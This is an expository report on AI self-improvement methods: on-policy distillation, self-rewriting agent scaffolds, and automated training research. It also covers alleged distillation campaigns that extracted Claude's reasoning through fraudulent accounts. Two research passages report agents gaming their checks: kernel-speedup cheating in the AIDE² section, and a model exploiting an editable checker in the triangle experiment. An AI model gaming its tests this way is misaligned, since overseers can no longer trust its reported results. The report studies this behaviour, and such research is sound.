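A student that learns from the teacher's text sees how to continue good solutions. If it then makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in a situation that its training never covered, and more errors tend to follow. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher score every token. The penalty for a token yₜ that the student wrote is

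cₜ = log pₜ(yₜ) − log qₜ(yₜ)

In the three-token example, the student receives a penalty of log(0.333/0.05) = 1.90 for writing C and 0.29 for writing B. It receives a bonus of 0.74 for writing A, because it writes A less often than the teacher would. The average penalty over the student's own choices is the reverse KL divergence, in which the student and teacher swap roles.

The teacher only has to supply one number per token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the most common version of the method. But it requires an interface that scores text the teacher didn't generate, which an ordinary chat service doesn't offer.

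Reinforcement learning also trains a student on its own attempts, but it often gives a single reward for a whole attempt, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step was at fault. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes how much computation on-policy distillation saves by giving denser feedback. It cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose starting model scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

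These hours don't include training the teacher. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model. The student caught up with the teacher in fewer than ten steps, using an estimated 1–2% of the compute. Reinforcement learning had used most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which the student could copy. Distillation can therefore pass on an ability with little compute once some other process has found it.

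On-policy distillation can also reverse some of the forgetting that repeated training causes. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the earlier version of the model as the teacher then raised the IFEval score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

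### How a student can pass its teacher

Once a student matches its teacher exactly, both losses are at their minimum and the student has nothing more to learn. A model that learns from an identical copy of itself starts at that point. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own unselected answers, the model got worse at following instructions, perhaps because random variation in each batch moved it away from where it started. On this view, distillation can only pass on abilities the teacher already has.

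However, the teacher doesn't have to work under the same conditions as the student. A model generally answers better with more time to think, tools, several attempts to choose from, or a good scaffold. If the student learns to give these better answers without the help, the gain becomes permanent, and the improved model can then receive the same help and become the next teacher. With A for the added help and D for distillation, each round is

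θₖ₊₁ = D(A(θₖ))

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017. Its network guided a search through possible moves, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected.

The loop levels off when the help no longer improves the answers. Suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and always makes the same mistake otherwise. Choosing the most common answer among many attempts gives the right answer to the first question and the wrong answer to the second. A student that learns these answers will score 100% and 0%, which raises the average from 45% to 50%, but further votes will change nothing. A check from outside the model, such as running a program against tests, could have identified the correct attempts at the second question.

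A student can also score higher than the model that taught it. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Qwen3-4B the reference solution to each mathematics problem and had it score the attempts of a second copy, which saw only the problem. After 100 training steps, the second copy's average on three competition tests had risen from 18.1% to 19.6%. It then taught a fresh copy of the original model, which reached 24.0%, although neither had reference solutions. With Qwen3-8B, the new student also beat its teacher, by a smaller margin of 1.9 points. A student can do this because a short training run stops well before exact imitation, which would only match the teacher's score. The teacher may also judge single steps better than it writes whole solutions.

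### What happened over repeated rounds

How much the student improves depends on when its teacher is replaced. When Wu and colleagues continued the first stage with the same teacher, the student scored 22.2% after 140 steps but 9.1% after 200. By then its text was unlike the original model's, and the frozen teacher's feedback no longer suited it. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) compares three schedules for replacing the teacher of a model that learns spatial reasoning from images. Replacing the teacher after every step eventually caused a collapse. With one teacher throughout, progress stopped after the first round. The model kept improving only when the teacher was replaced between rounds.

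Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive results in *LoOPSD*. They gave the teacher extra computation by running a block of its layers twice. In each round, they searched for the most helpful block to repeat, then trained an ordinary copy of the model to match the teacher. They allowed up to ten rounds and limited each answer to 400 tokens of thinking. The table gives accuracy before training, after the first round and at the end.

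| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ProofWriter (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3% → 78.1% → 79.6% | 33.2% → 44.4% → 44.8% | 42.5% → 42.1% → 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.0% → 84.4% → 89.8% | 36.0% → 46.0% → 50.2% | 63.3% → 68.0% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 87.7% → 90.7% | 39.0% → 45.0% → 49.6% | 65.4% → 72.9% → 79.4% |

In mathematics, the first round produced more than half of the gain for every model and nearly all of it for the smallest. Later rounds contributed much more in logic. The models may largely have learned to finish their reasoning within the limit. A teacher that did not repeat layers but was told to be concise brought Qwen3-1.7B to 76.7% on GSM8K in a single round. That teacher needs only a prompt and token probabilities, while repeating layers requires control over how the model runs.

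Other experiments also show diminishing returns. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), which adapts the teacher to the student's writing before each round, the first round added 3.8 points over ordinary on-policy distillation and the second added 1.3. The experiment did not include an equally long run with an unchanged teacher, so even the second gain may come partly from extra training. *ReTeach* (2026) tested stronger help within a single round by letting the teacher reflect on its failures and try again. The student scored 63.5% on physics questions when the teacher reflected once, 64.2% when it reflected twice and 64.4% when it reflected three times. The last gain was small because the third attempt corrected few additional answers.

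MASS is an exception. Its second cycle brought a larger gain on new tasks than its first, though it ran for only two cycles. Developers also use self-distillation commercially. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-software company Cursor, as an example.

### The disputes over frontier models

The largest reported use of output-only distillation is between competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these requests to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September the alleged numbers were much higher, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

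| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The main target was Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't normally show in full. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding the same instruction to each request, then used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, the Qwen3.5 models in the weight-editing experiments had already gained some of their ability from Claude's outputs. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the coded references that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

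Other American accusations focus on Moonshot. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

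The accused companies have mostly not replied in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made no statement when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. Chen and Zhang's (2026) Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as lacking evidence and said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

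Anthropic supports export controls against China and competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its account records. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the student models learned. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a smaller effect. He argues that developers use a stronger model's outputs, in datasets of around a million prompts, mainly to start off a new model's reasoning, and then do extensive reinforcement learning and further data work. He also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3.

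### From copying style to copying ability

Early attempts at output-only distillation gave good reason to doubt the method. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mainly copied ChatGPT's confident style, and in tests of knowledge and reasoning they improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily.

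Stronger starting models trained on long written reasoning have since shown clear gains in ability on tests with definite answers. Thinking Machines cites AIME 2024 scores of 55.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 69.7% for one with 14 billion. Both learned from 800,000 examples written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using only the text. R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8%.

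Training on a stronger model's answers can still bring little improvement. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200,000 GPT-5-Chat answers. Ordinary training on the text raised its score on chat questions from 50.0 to 50.6, but on a different set of instructions its score fell from 49.1 to 48.2. They then trained a second model to tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, and rewarded the student for answers that the second model classified as GPT-5-Chat's. This raised the scores to 52.1 and 50.4, although the student's wording overlapped less with GPT-5-Chat's. But another language model, GPT-4o, did the scoring, and GPT-5-Chat got only 51.7 and 49.8, so the scores are weak evidence of ability on hard problems.

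### What is lost with outputs alone

The clearest loss is in efficiency. Thinking Machines estimates that raising an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% takes 9 to 30 times as much compute with the teacher's text as with on-policy scoring. The higher figure includes the compute used to generate the text. Both figures are extrapolated, because nobody ran the text-only training to 70%.

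Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student consults a stronger model that returns only text. A copy of the student that has seen the advice then scores the student's own attempts. Trained this way, the student averaged a 59.8% success rate without the adviser, compared with 55.4% when it learned by imitating the responses it had produced with the adviser's help.

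The student also copies its teacher less faithfully, because a limited set of answers omits much of what the teacher would do on other prompts. This matters little if the student is meant to surpass its teacher, but it can matter a great deal for safety. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to models distilled from it, so a successor could gain Claude's abilities without those safeguards.

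The student's final performance need not be lower, because with unlimited text both losses have the same minimum. The 96% recovery in Nie and colleagues' experiment suggests that the shortfall can be small in practice, at least for a narrow skill and a student of the same size. DeepSeek-R1's students ended further behind their teacher, but they were also far smaller. Leaving the reasoning out of the outputs is a more serious limit. Lambert thinks answers without it would be very hard to train on, and Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning to make copied transcripts less useful. A developer that distils its own model can record the full reasoning and the token probabilities, even if no AI system has permission to read the weights.

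## Improving the scaffold around a frozen model

A distilled student model keeps the benefit of a scaffold after the scaffold is removed. A developer can instead keep improving the scaffold and leave the weights unchanged. All the files to be edited are outside the network, so an agent that improves its own scaffold needs only black-box access to its model.

The scaffold determines what the model sees and what happens to its output. A new prompt may ask for solutions that hold up on unseen data. A better tool may return the whole output of a command instead of the first few lines. The memory may keep a short list of recent errors in place of a full transcript, and new control code may try a different approach when progress stalls. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) writes the general problem as

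max over H of J(M, H), where J(M, H) = E[r(τ, x)]

Here M is the frozen model, H is the scaffold, x is a task, τ is the record of one attempt at it, and r is the score. H is program text, so it has no gradient to follow. Current systems write modified versions of H, usually run them on tasks, and keep the ones that do well.

### From STOP to the Darwin Gödel Machine

An early system of this kind is described in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). It starts with a seed improver, I₀, a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on itself:

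Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. STOP therefore selects for something close to g, the ability to produce improvements. The method relies on the assumption that a program good at improving other code will also be good at improving itself. This worked with GPT-4, but the improver got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The model also made fewer useful changes when it had only an English description of û instead of the source code.

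STOP's improver is a single short program. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), or DGM, applies the idea to a complete coding agent and replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. One cycle has four steps:

1. The software chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents are more likely to be parents, as are agents with few offspring.
2. A model reads records of the parent's work on test problems and suggests one change. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code.
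3. The resulting child attempts a set of programming problems.
4. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the software discards it.

The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that brings no gain at first may make a later gain possible. Over 80 cycles, DGM's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also outperformed the starting agent when it ran on other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

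In a control run, the starting agent made every change, and the gains tapered off sooner. This suggests that better coding agents also make somewhat better changes to themselves. But the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed, so DGM cannot improve its own search. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), chooses parents differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants.

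### Eight days of AIDE²

DGM measures programming ability, which is only part of AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead tried to improve an agent's ability to do research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measure of how well it works, and tries to improve the code. The tasks are training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for hard combinatorial problems, and improving other agents' scaffolds. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

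The research agent sees a public score for each solution it tries. When it has spent a fixed amount of money on model calls and on running its solutions, it submits one solution, which the software scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average private score over T tasks:

G(a) = (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

where x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a submits for task t. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its grade is higher. The fixed budget means that an agent cannot win by spending more, and the private data make it harder to win by overfitting. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public scores.

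The main run lasted eight days without human intervention and produced 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own production agent, which people had spent two years engineering, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final grade is probably a little too high because it is the best of many noisy measurements, while the production agent's score was not selected this way.

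The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions and FML-Bench of research codebases. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the selection tasks. The table gives scores with one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
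|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent from step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beats the stripped-down starting agent on all four benchmarks. It clearly beats the human-engineered agent only on ALE-Bench, where the human-engineered agent does no better than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the two score about the same, and the WeatherBench 2 comparison is based on three runs of one task.

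Most of the accepted changes are familiar engineering techniques. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and included the full search history in most of its prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it continues the best solution under a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for further attempts. Some changes had no effect, such as a new rule that penalised solutions with suspiciously high scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed this rule over the held-out runs and found that it never changed which solution the agent chose.

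The final agent also cheated less on separate tasks that involved speeding up small programs called GPU kernels. Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as cheating if it crashed or lost most of its measured speedup in a real training run. The starting agent cheated in 55% of cases, the human-engineered agent in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. With 38 cases, the final agent cheated in about nine fewer than the starting agent and about three fewer than the human-engineered agent.

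The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the final scaffold scored 1858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the starting scaffold scored 1796. Part of this gain came from fixing a fault, since 48 of the starting scaffold's 300 runs at this budget ended early when their prompts exceeded the context window. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

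These results show that automated search can improve a research agent, but the agent did not improve itself. The human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites of the research agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". Starting from the agent accepted at step 47, they ran the outer loop three times with that agent writing the changes and three times with the human-engineered one, for 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The self-improved agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the human-engineered one after about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The original run had ended at 0.778, so all three ways of continuing from step 47 led to about the same grade. We would expect this if Gemini 3 Flash were near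 a limit on these tasks at this budget, although the noise could hide further progress.

### ELITE and the cost of testing

Testing each new agent accounts for most of the cost of such a search. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to do without this testing in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In each generation of their system, ELITE, the model reads the current agent's code, proposes seven changes that each target a particular weakness, and implements each change in a separate copy. It then compares the seven programs, decides which mechanisms are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. In one case, it combined a tool that returns a command's complete output with one that reports whether the command succeeded.

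Automatic checks reject any agent that doesn't start, lacks a required interface or fails a short trial of its main functions. Agents attempt benchmark problems only after the ten generations are over. Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with their own runs of DGM and HGM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to solve the problems and to edit the agent. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during search | Hours |
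|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

The SWE-bench Pro scores cover 60 problems, and DGM and HGM used those problems to choose their agents. Their gains almost disappear on the other two tests, which looks like overfitting. But ELITE used no results from SWE-bench Pro and still gained 25.6 points on it, compared with 9.3 on SWE-bench Verified. The starting scaffold must therefore have limited performance more on SWE-bench Pro, which would explain part of the contrast in DGM and HGM too.

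Another variant shows the effect of selection more directly. It kept ELITE's seven separate changes but tested the resulting agents on 30 of the problems and chose the best. In a single run, it scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, higher than ELITE, but 62.0% on Polyglot, lower than the starting agent.

ELITE still depends on feedback from running code. Without the automatic checks, its average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, no better than at the start. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, only five of the ten generations produced an accepted agent. The first of these, a revision of a basic scaffold, accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four together added 5.0 points, with two setbacks on the way.

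A stronger starting point gave a smaller but steadier gain. With Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-swe-agent, an established coding scaffold, the score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The total gain was seven problems out of 60, measured in one run. The score on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 70.0% to 78.0%.

### A ceiling for fixed weights

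If a model's weights never change, it seems that better scaffolds must eventually stop helping. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, make this argument precise. Let V(z) be the quality of a piece of work z, on a scale from 0 to 1. For weights W and a scaffold C, let V\*(W, C) be the upper limit on the quality the agent can reach. The ceiling for the weights is then the limit over all the scaffolds that the model can build:

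V\*(W) = sup over C of V\*(W, C)

Suppose the agent revises its work in rounds, and round t raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ > 0. If quality can never exceed some ceiling B, the gains must fit into the room between the starting quality and B:

Σₜ ηₜ ≤ B − V(z₀)

If an agent's score has a ceiling, the agent can keep improving forever only if its gains shrink towards zero. For example, a score that starts at 0.6 and cannot exceed 0.9 can rise by 0.05 at most six times. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this a stationarity result because it applies when the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. Steady gains can continue only if that set keeps growing.

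To apply the result to self-improving agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the weights stay frozen. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and can then find patches it previously could not check. The second is that V\*(W) limits what any of these scaffolds can achieve. Together the assumptions imply that scaffold improvement levels off eventually, but not that it is levelling off now. The researchers therefore warn that frozen weights alone do not prove saturation, and they want auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

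The warning is sound, but the mathematics has little to do with weights. Any score with a maximum of 1 must level off, even if the system retrains itself every day. The result also gives no rate, so a large gain can still follow a long plateau. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are wrong to say that a scaffold whose gains shrink must level off, because a measure without a maximum, such as the speed of a program, can grow without limit even as the gains shrink. If round t adds 0.1/t, for example, the total passes 0.29 after ten rounds and 0.74 after a thousand, and it eventually exceeds any number.

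The first assumption is plausible, because tools can supply things the weights lack. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the scaffold of a small question-answering model without changing the model, and the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer rose from 27% to 61%. This does not quite prove the assumption, since the new scaffold might have found the same answers more reliably rather than found new ones. To tell these apart, one would have to count the problems the agent solves at least once in many tries with each scaffold.

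Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose such an experiment but have not run it. They would evaluate the same frozen model with no tools, then with the ability to run tests, then with code search, and finally with the ability to write and keep tools. If the number of problems solved at least once stayed the same throughout, the first assumption would fail for these scaffolds.

The data they did collect do not test it. Two Claude models each had four rounds to fix 55 software problems under fixed scaffolds, and Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 in the second round to 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. But problems already solved count as zero gain, and the remaining ones are harder, so the average would fall even without a ceiling. In records of 401 real development sessions with AI, successive commits also changed less and less code, but the same was true of 9,395 sessions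 by human programmers from before AI tools.

The second assumption depends on what counts as a scaffold. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent improved a scaffold for classifying Chinese criminal cases. The resulting scaffold trained a conventional text classifier on the example cases, so much of the work no longer depended on the language model. The language model's weights stayed frozen, but the system had gained new trained parameters. An agent that can write training code could in principle also train another language model, which belongs to research on successors. If such a model counts as part of the scaffold, V\*(W) may be far above what the frozen model could do alone. Otherwise, V\*(W) is a real constraint, but the agent can get around it without changing its own weights.

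Nobody has measured V\*(W) for any model. How close a frozen model gets to this ceiling also depends on how well it writes scaffolds, as STOP's failure with GPT-3.5 illustrates. It could stop improving well below the ceiling because it never generates the right change.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

If the weights limit how much scaffold changes can help, training the model should make further changes worthwhile. Several groups have tested this by alternating between training and scaffold search. In Kim and colleagues' method, WHALE, a small Qwen3.5 model first trains on its own correct attempts under the current scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 then spends six rounds looking for a better scaffold for the updated model, writing three candidates per round and testing each on 256 problems. The cycle repeats. For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran the same amount of training with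 the scaffold fixed, and the same amount of scaffold search with the weights fixed.

Hebbar and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to solve the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided when to change the scaffold and when to train, switching to training once scaffold changes stopped helping. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a single model, Qwen3-8B, both solved the tasks and edited the scaffold, and reinforcement learning updated its weights based on the results.

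| Study | Task | Scaffold only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answering questions with a search tool | 38.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Chess puzzles | 19.8% | 22.2% | 29.8% |
| Hebbar and colleagues | Classifying criminal cases | 50.0% | not tested | 70.1% |
| Hebbar and colleagues | Speeding up a GPU kernel (1,500 divided by runtime in microseconds) | 0.120 | not tested | 1.475 |
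| Hebbar and colleagues | Removing noise from gene data (maximum 1) | 0.241 | not tested | 0.289 |
| Luo and colleagues | Placing 11 points in a triangle (smallest area formed) | 0.0219 | not tested | 0.0361 |

Only Kim and colleagues tested all three conditions. Adding weight updates to scaffold search gained 10 points in question answering and chess and 24 in mathematics. Adding scaffold search to weight updates gained between 8 and 10 points. The better one to start with depended on the task. In question answering, scaffold search matched the best result of training with about 6% as many attempts by the small model, not counting Claude Opus 4.7's work. The starting scaffold returned a single short passage and stopped after two turns, so there was an obvious improvement to make.

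In mathematics, 96% of the small model's answers initially ran out of tokens, a problem also seen in the weight-editing experiments. Training the model on its own finished answers reduced this to 31%. Scaffold search tried limiting answer length and adding a step to recover the final answer, with almost no success. Training may not be the only fix, though, because the search could change prompts, tools and stopping rules but not the sampling settings or whether the model used thinking mode. For the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, Yang and colleagues got most of the benefit of a weight edit by turning thinking off. A search that could change such settings might have done much better than 0.4%.

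The order of the changes also mattered. When Kim and colleagues did all the training before any scaffold search, the model reached 43.0% in question answering and 15.6% in mathematics, well below the results of alternating. They suggest that long training adapts a model too closely to a scaffold that is about to change. Shorter training phases did better still, reaching 50.1% and 28.3%. In the main comparison, searching over prompts alone instead of the full scaffold lowered scores by 4 to 13 points, so the gains came partly from changes to the code.

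All these scores are somewhat too high, because Kim and colleagues report the best test-set score each method reached. The mathematics test has only 60 problems, each attempted eight times. The joint method's lead is still large and appears in all ten datasets they used. It is less clear whether the lead would hold for large models, which start with fewer basic faults.

The other studies are weaker evidence of what weight updates add. In SIA, training always came after the scaffold had stopped improving, and no comparison run used the same extra compute for more scaffold search. The 20-point gain on criminal cases may be inflated, since Hebbar and colleagues describe the training attempts as programs that ran on the test cases. In the gene-data task, the decisive change after training was two lines of code that round the results to non-negative integers. The untrained model could almost certainly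 have written those lines, so training may have helped it find the idea rather than given it a new ability.

The GPU kernel result is more impressive. Scaffold changes left the runtime at 12,483 microseconds, and training reduced it to 1,017, below the previous record of 1,161. But the model trained on the same kernel it was trying to speed up, just as Qwen3-8B trained on the triangle problem it was trying to solve. Both experiments used training to search for one good solution, so the gains may not carry over to other problems.

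The triangle experiment also shows a danger of letting an agent edit its own tests. Luo and colleagues deliberately started with a checker that did not verify that the points were inside the triangle, and the model soon exploited this by placing them far outside. It fixed the checker only after an external one, which it could not edit, scored the solution zero. In a text-classification task without this problem, Qwen3-8B wrote itself a better memory and a better way to retrieve examples. Its accuracy reached 87.0%, compared with 59.4% for the same model with five examples in its prompt, and matched that of a much larger model whose scaffold Claude Code had written.

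*Harness-S* (2026) calls this family of methods harness-policy optimisation, where "policy" means the model being trained. The methods differ in which model learns. In *Evo²* (2026), the model that solves the tasks stays frozen and training improves the model that edits the scaffold, so the system directly trains the ability to produce improvements. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains both the solver and the scaffold writer on the same task results. *HarnessForge* (2026) keeps several scaffolds and trains a separate small set of added weights for each. *Harness-S* uses specialised scaffolds only during training, to solve problems the model can't solve with the ordinary one, and then teaches the model to work without the specialised scaffolds.

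The comparisons in the table are the closest available measure of how much a self-improving agent would lose if its weights could not change. They do not measure the value of reading the weights, because in each study an optimiser computed the updates and the agents needed only a training interface.

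## Research that trains successor models

AI research can produce a better successor without changing the model that does the research. Human researchers improve models by writing training code, running experiments and comparing results, and an AI agent can do this work with the same tools. A better training recipe also has wider benefits than an edit to one model, because developers can use it for every model they train afterwards.

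### From an idea to a successor

A new idea usually goes through four steps before it reaches a successor.

| Step | What the researcher needs | Weights involved |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change to the architecture, data, training objective or code | Existing code, papers and the results of earlier experiments | None |
| Train small models with and without the change | Training code, data, compute and an evaluation | Those of the small models |
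| Repeat the comparison with larger models | The same, with much more compute | Those of the larger test models |
| Train the successor | The full dataset, most of the compute and a final evaluation | Those of the successor |

None of these steps takes the researching model's own weights as input, and a training job can handle the test models' weights. But the agent needs more than the training interface described earlier, because trying a new architecture or objective requires changing the training code.

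The third step is necessary because an improvement on small models can shrink or disappear on larger ones. Let L_old(C) and L_new(C) be the errors that the old and new recipes reach with training compute C. The compute multiplier m(C) is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one:

L_old(m(C) × C) = L_new(C)

Suppose m is 1.30 at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and 1.15 at 10²⁰. If it keeps falling by 0.15 with each hundredfold increase in compute, it reaches 1 at 10²², and beyond that the change does harm. A test at 10¹⁸ alone would have missed the decline. Running both recipes at both smaller sizes takes about 2% of the compute of a single run at 10²², and can prevent the change from being used in larger runs that it would make worse.

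### Automated searches for faster training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (May 2025) has shortened the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It keeps a collection of programs, prompts Gemini models to change them, runs the results and builds on those that score best. One target was a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size using half of a set of shapes from real workloads, and DeepMind kept the other half for testing.

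The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall reduction is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If a component takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by f(1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23 and a fall of 1%, f is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. DeepMind also reported that days of automated search replaced months of engineering work.

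AlphaEvolve did not need Gemini's weights to optimize a matrix multiplication kernel. The kernel multiplies matrices the same way whatever numbers they contain, so DeepMind could time it without a trained model.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits a single training file, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's error on unseen text goes down. In a run of about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These still worked when Karpathy applied them to a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The agent did the first two steps in the table, and Karpathy did a modest version of the third.

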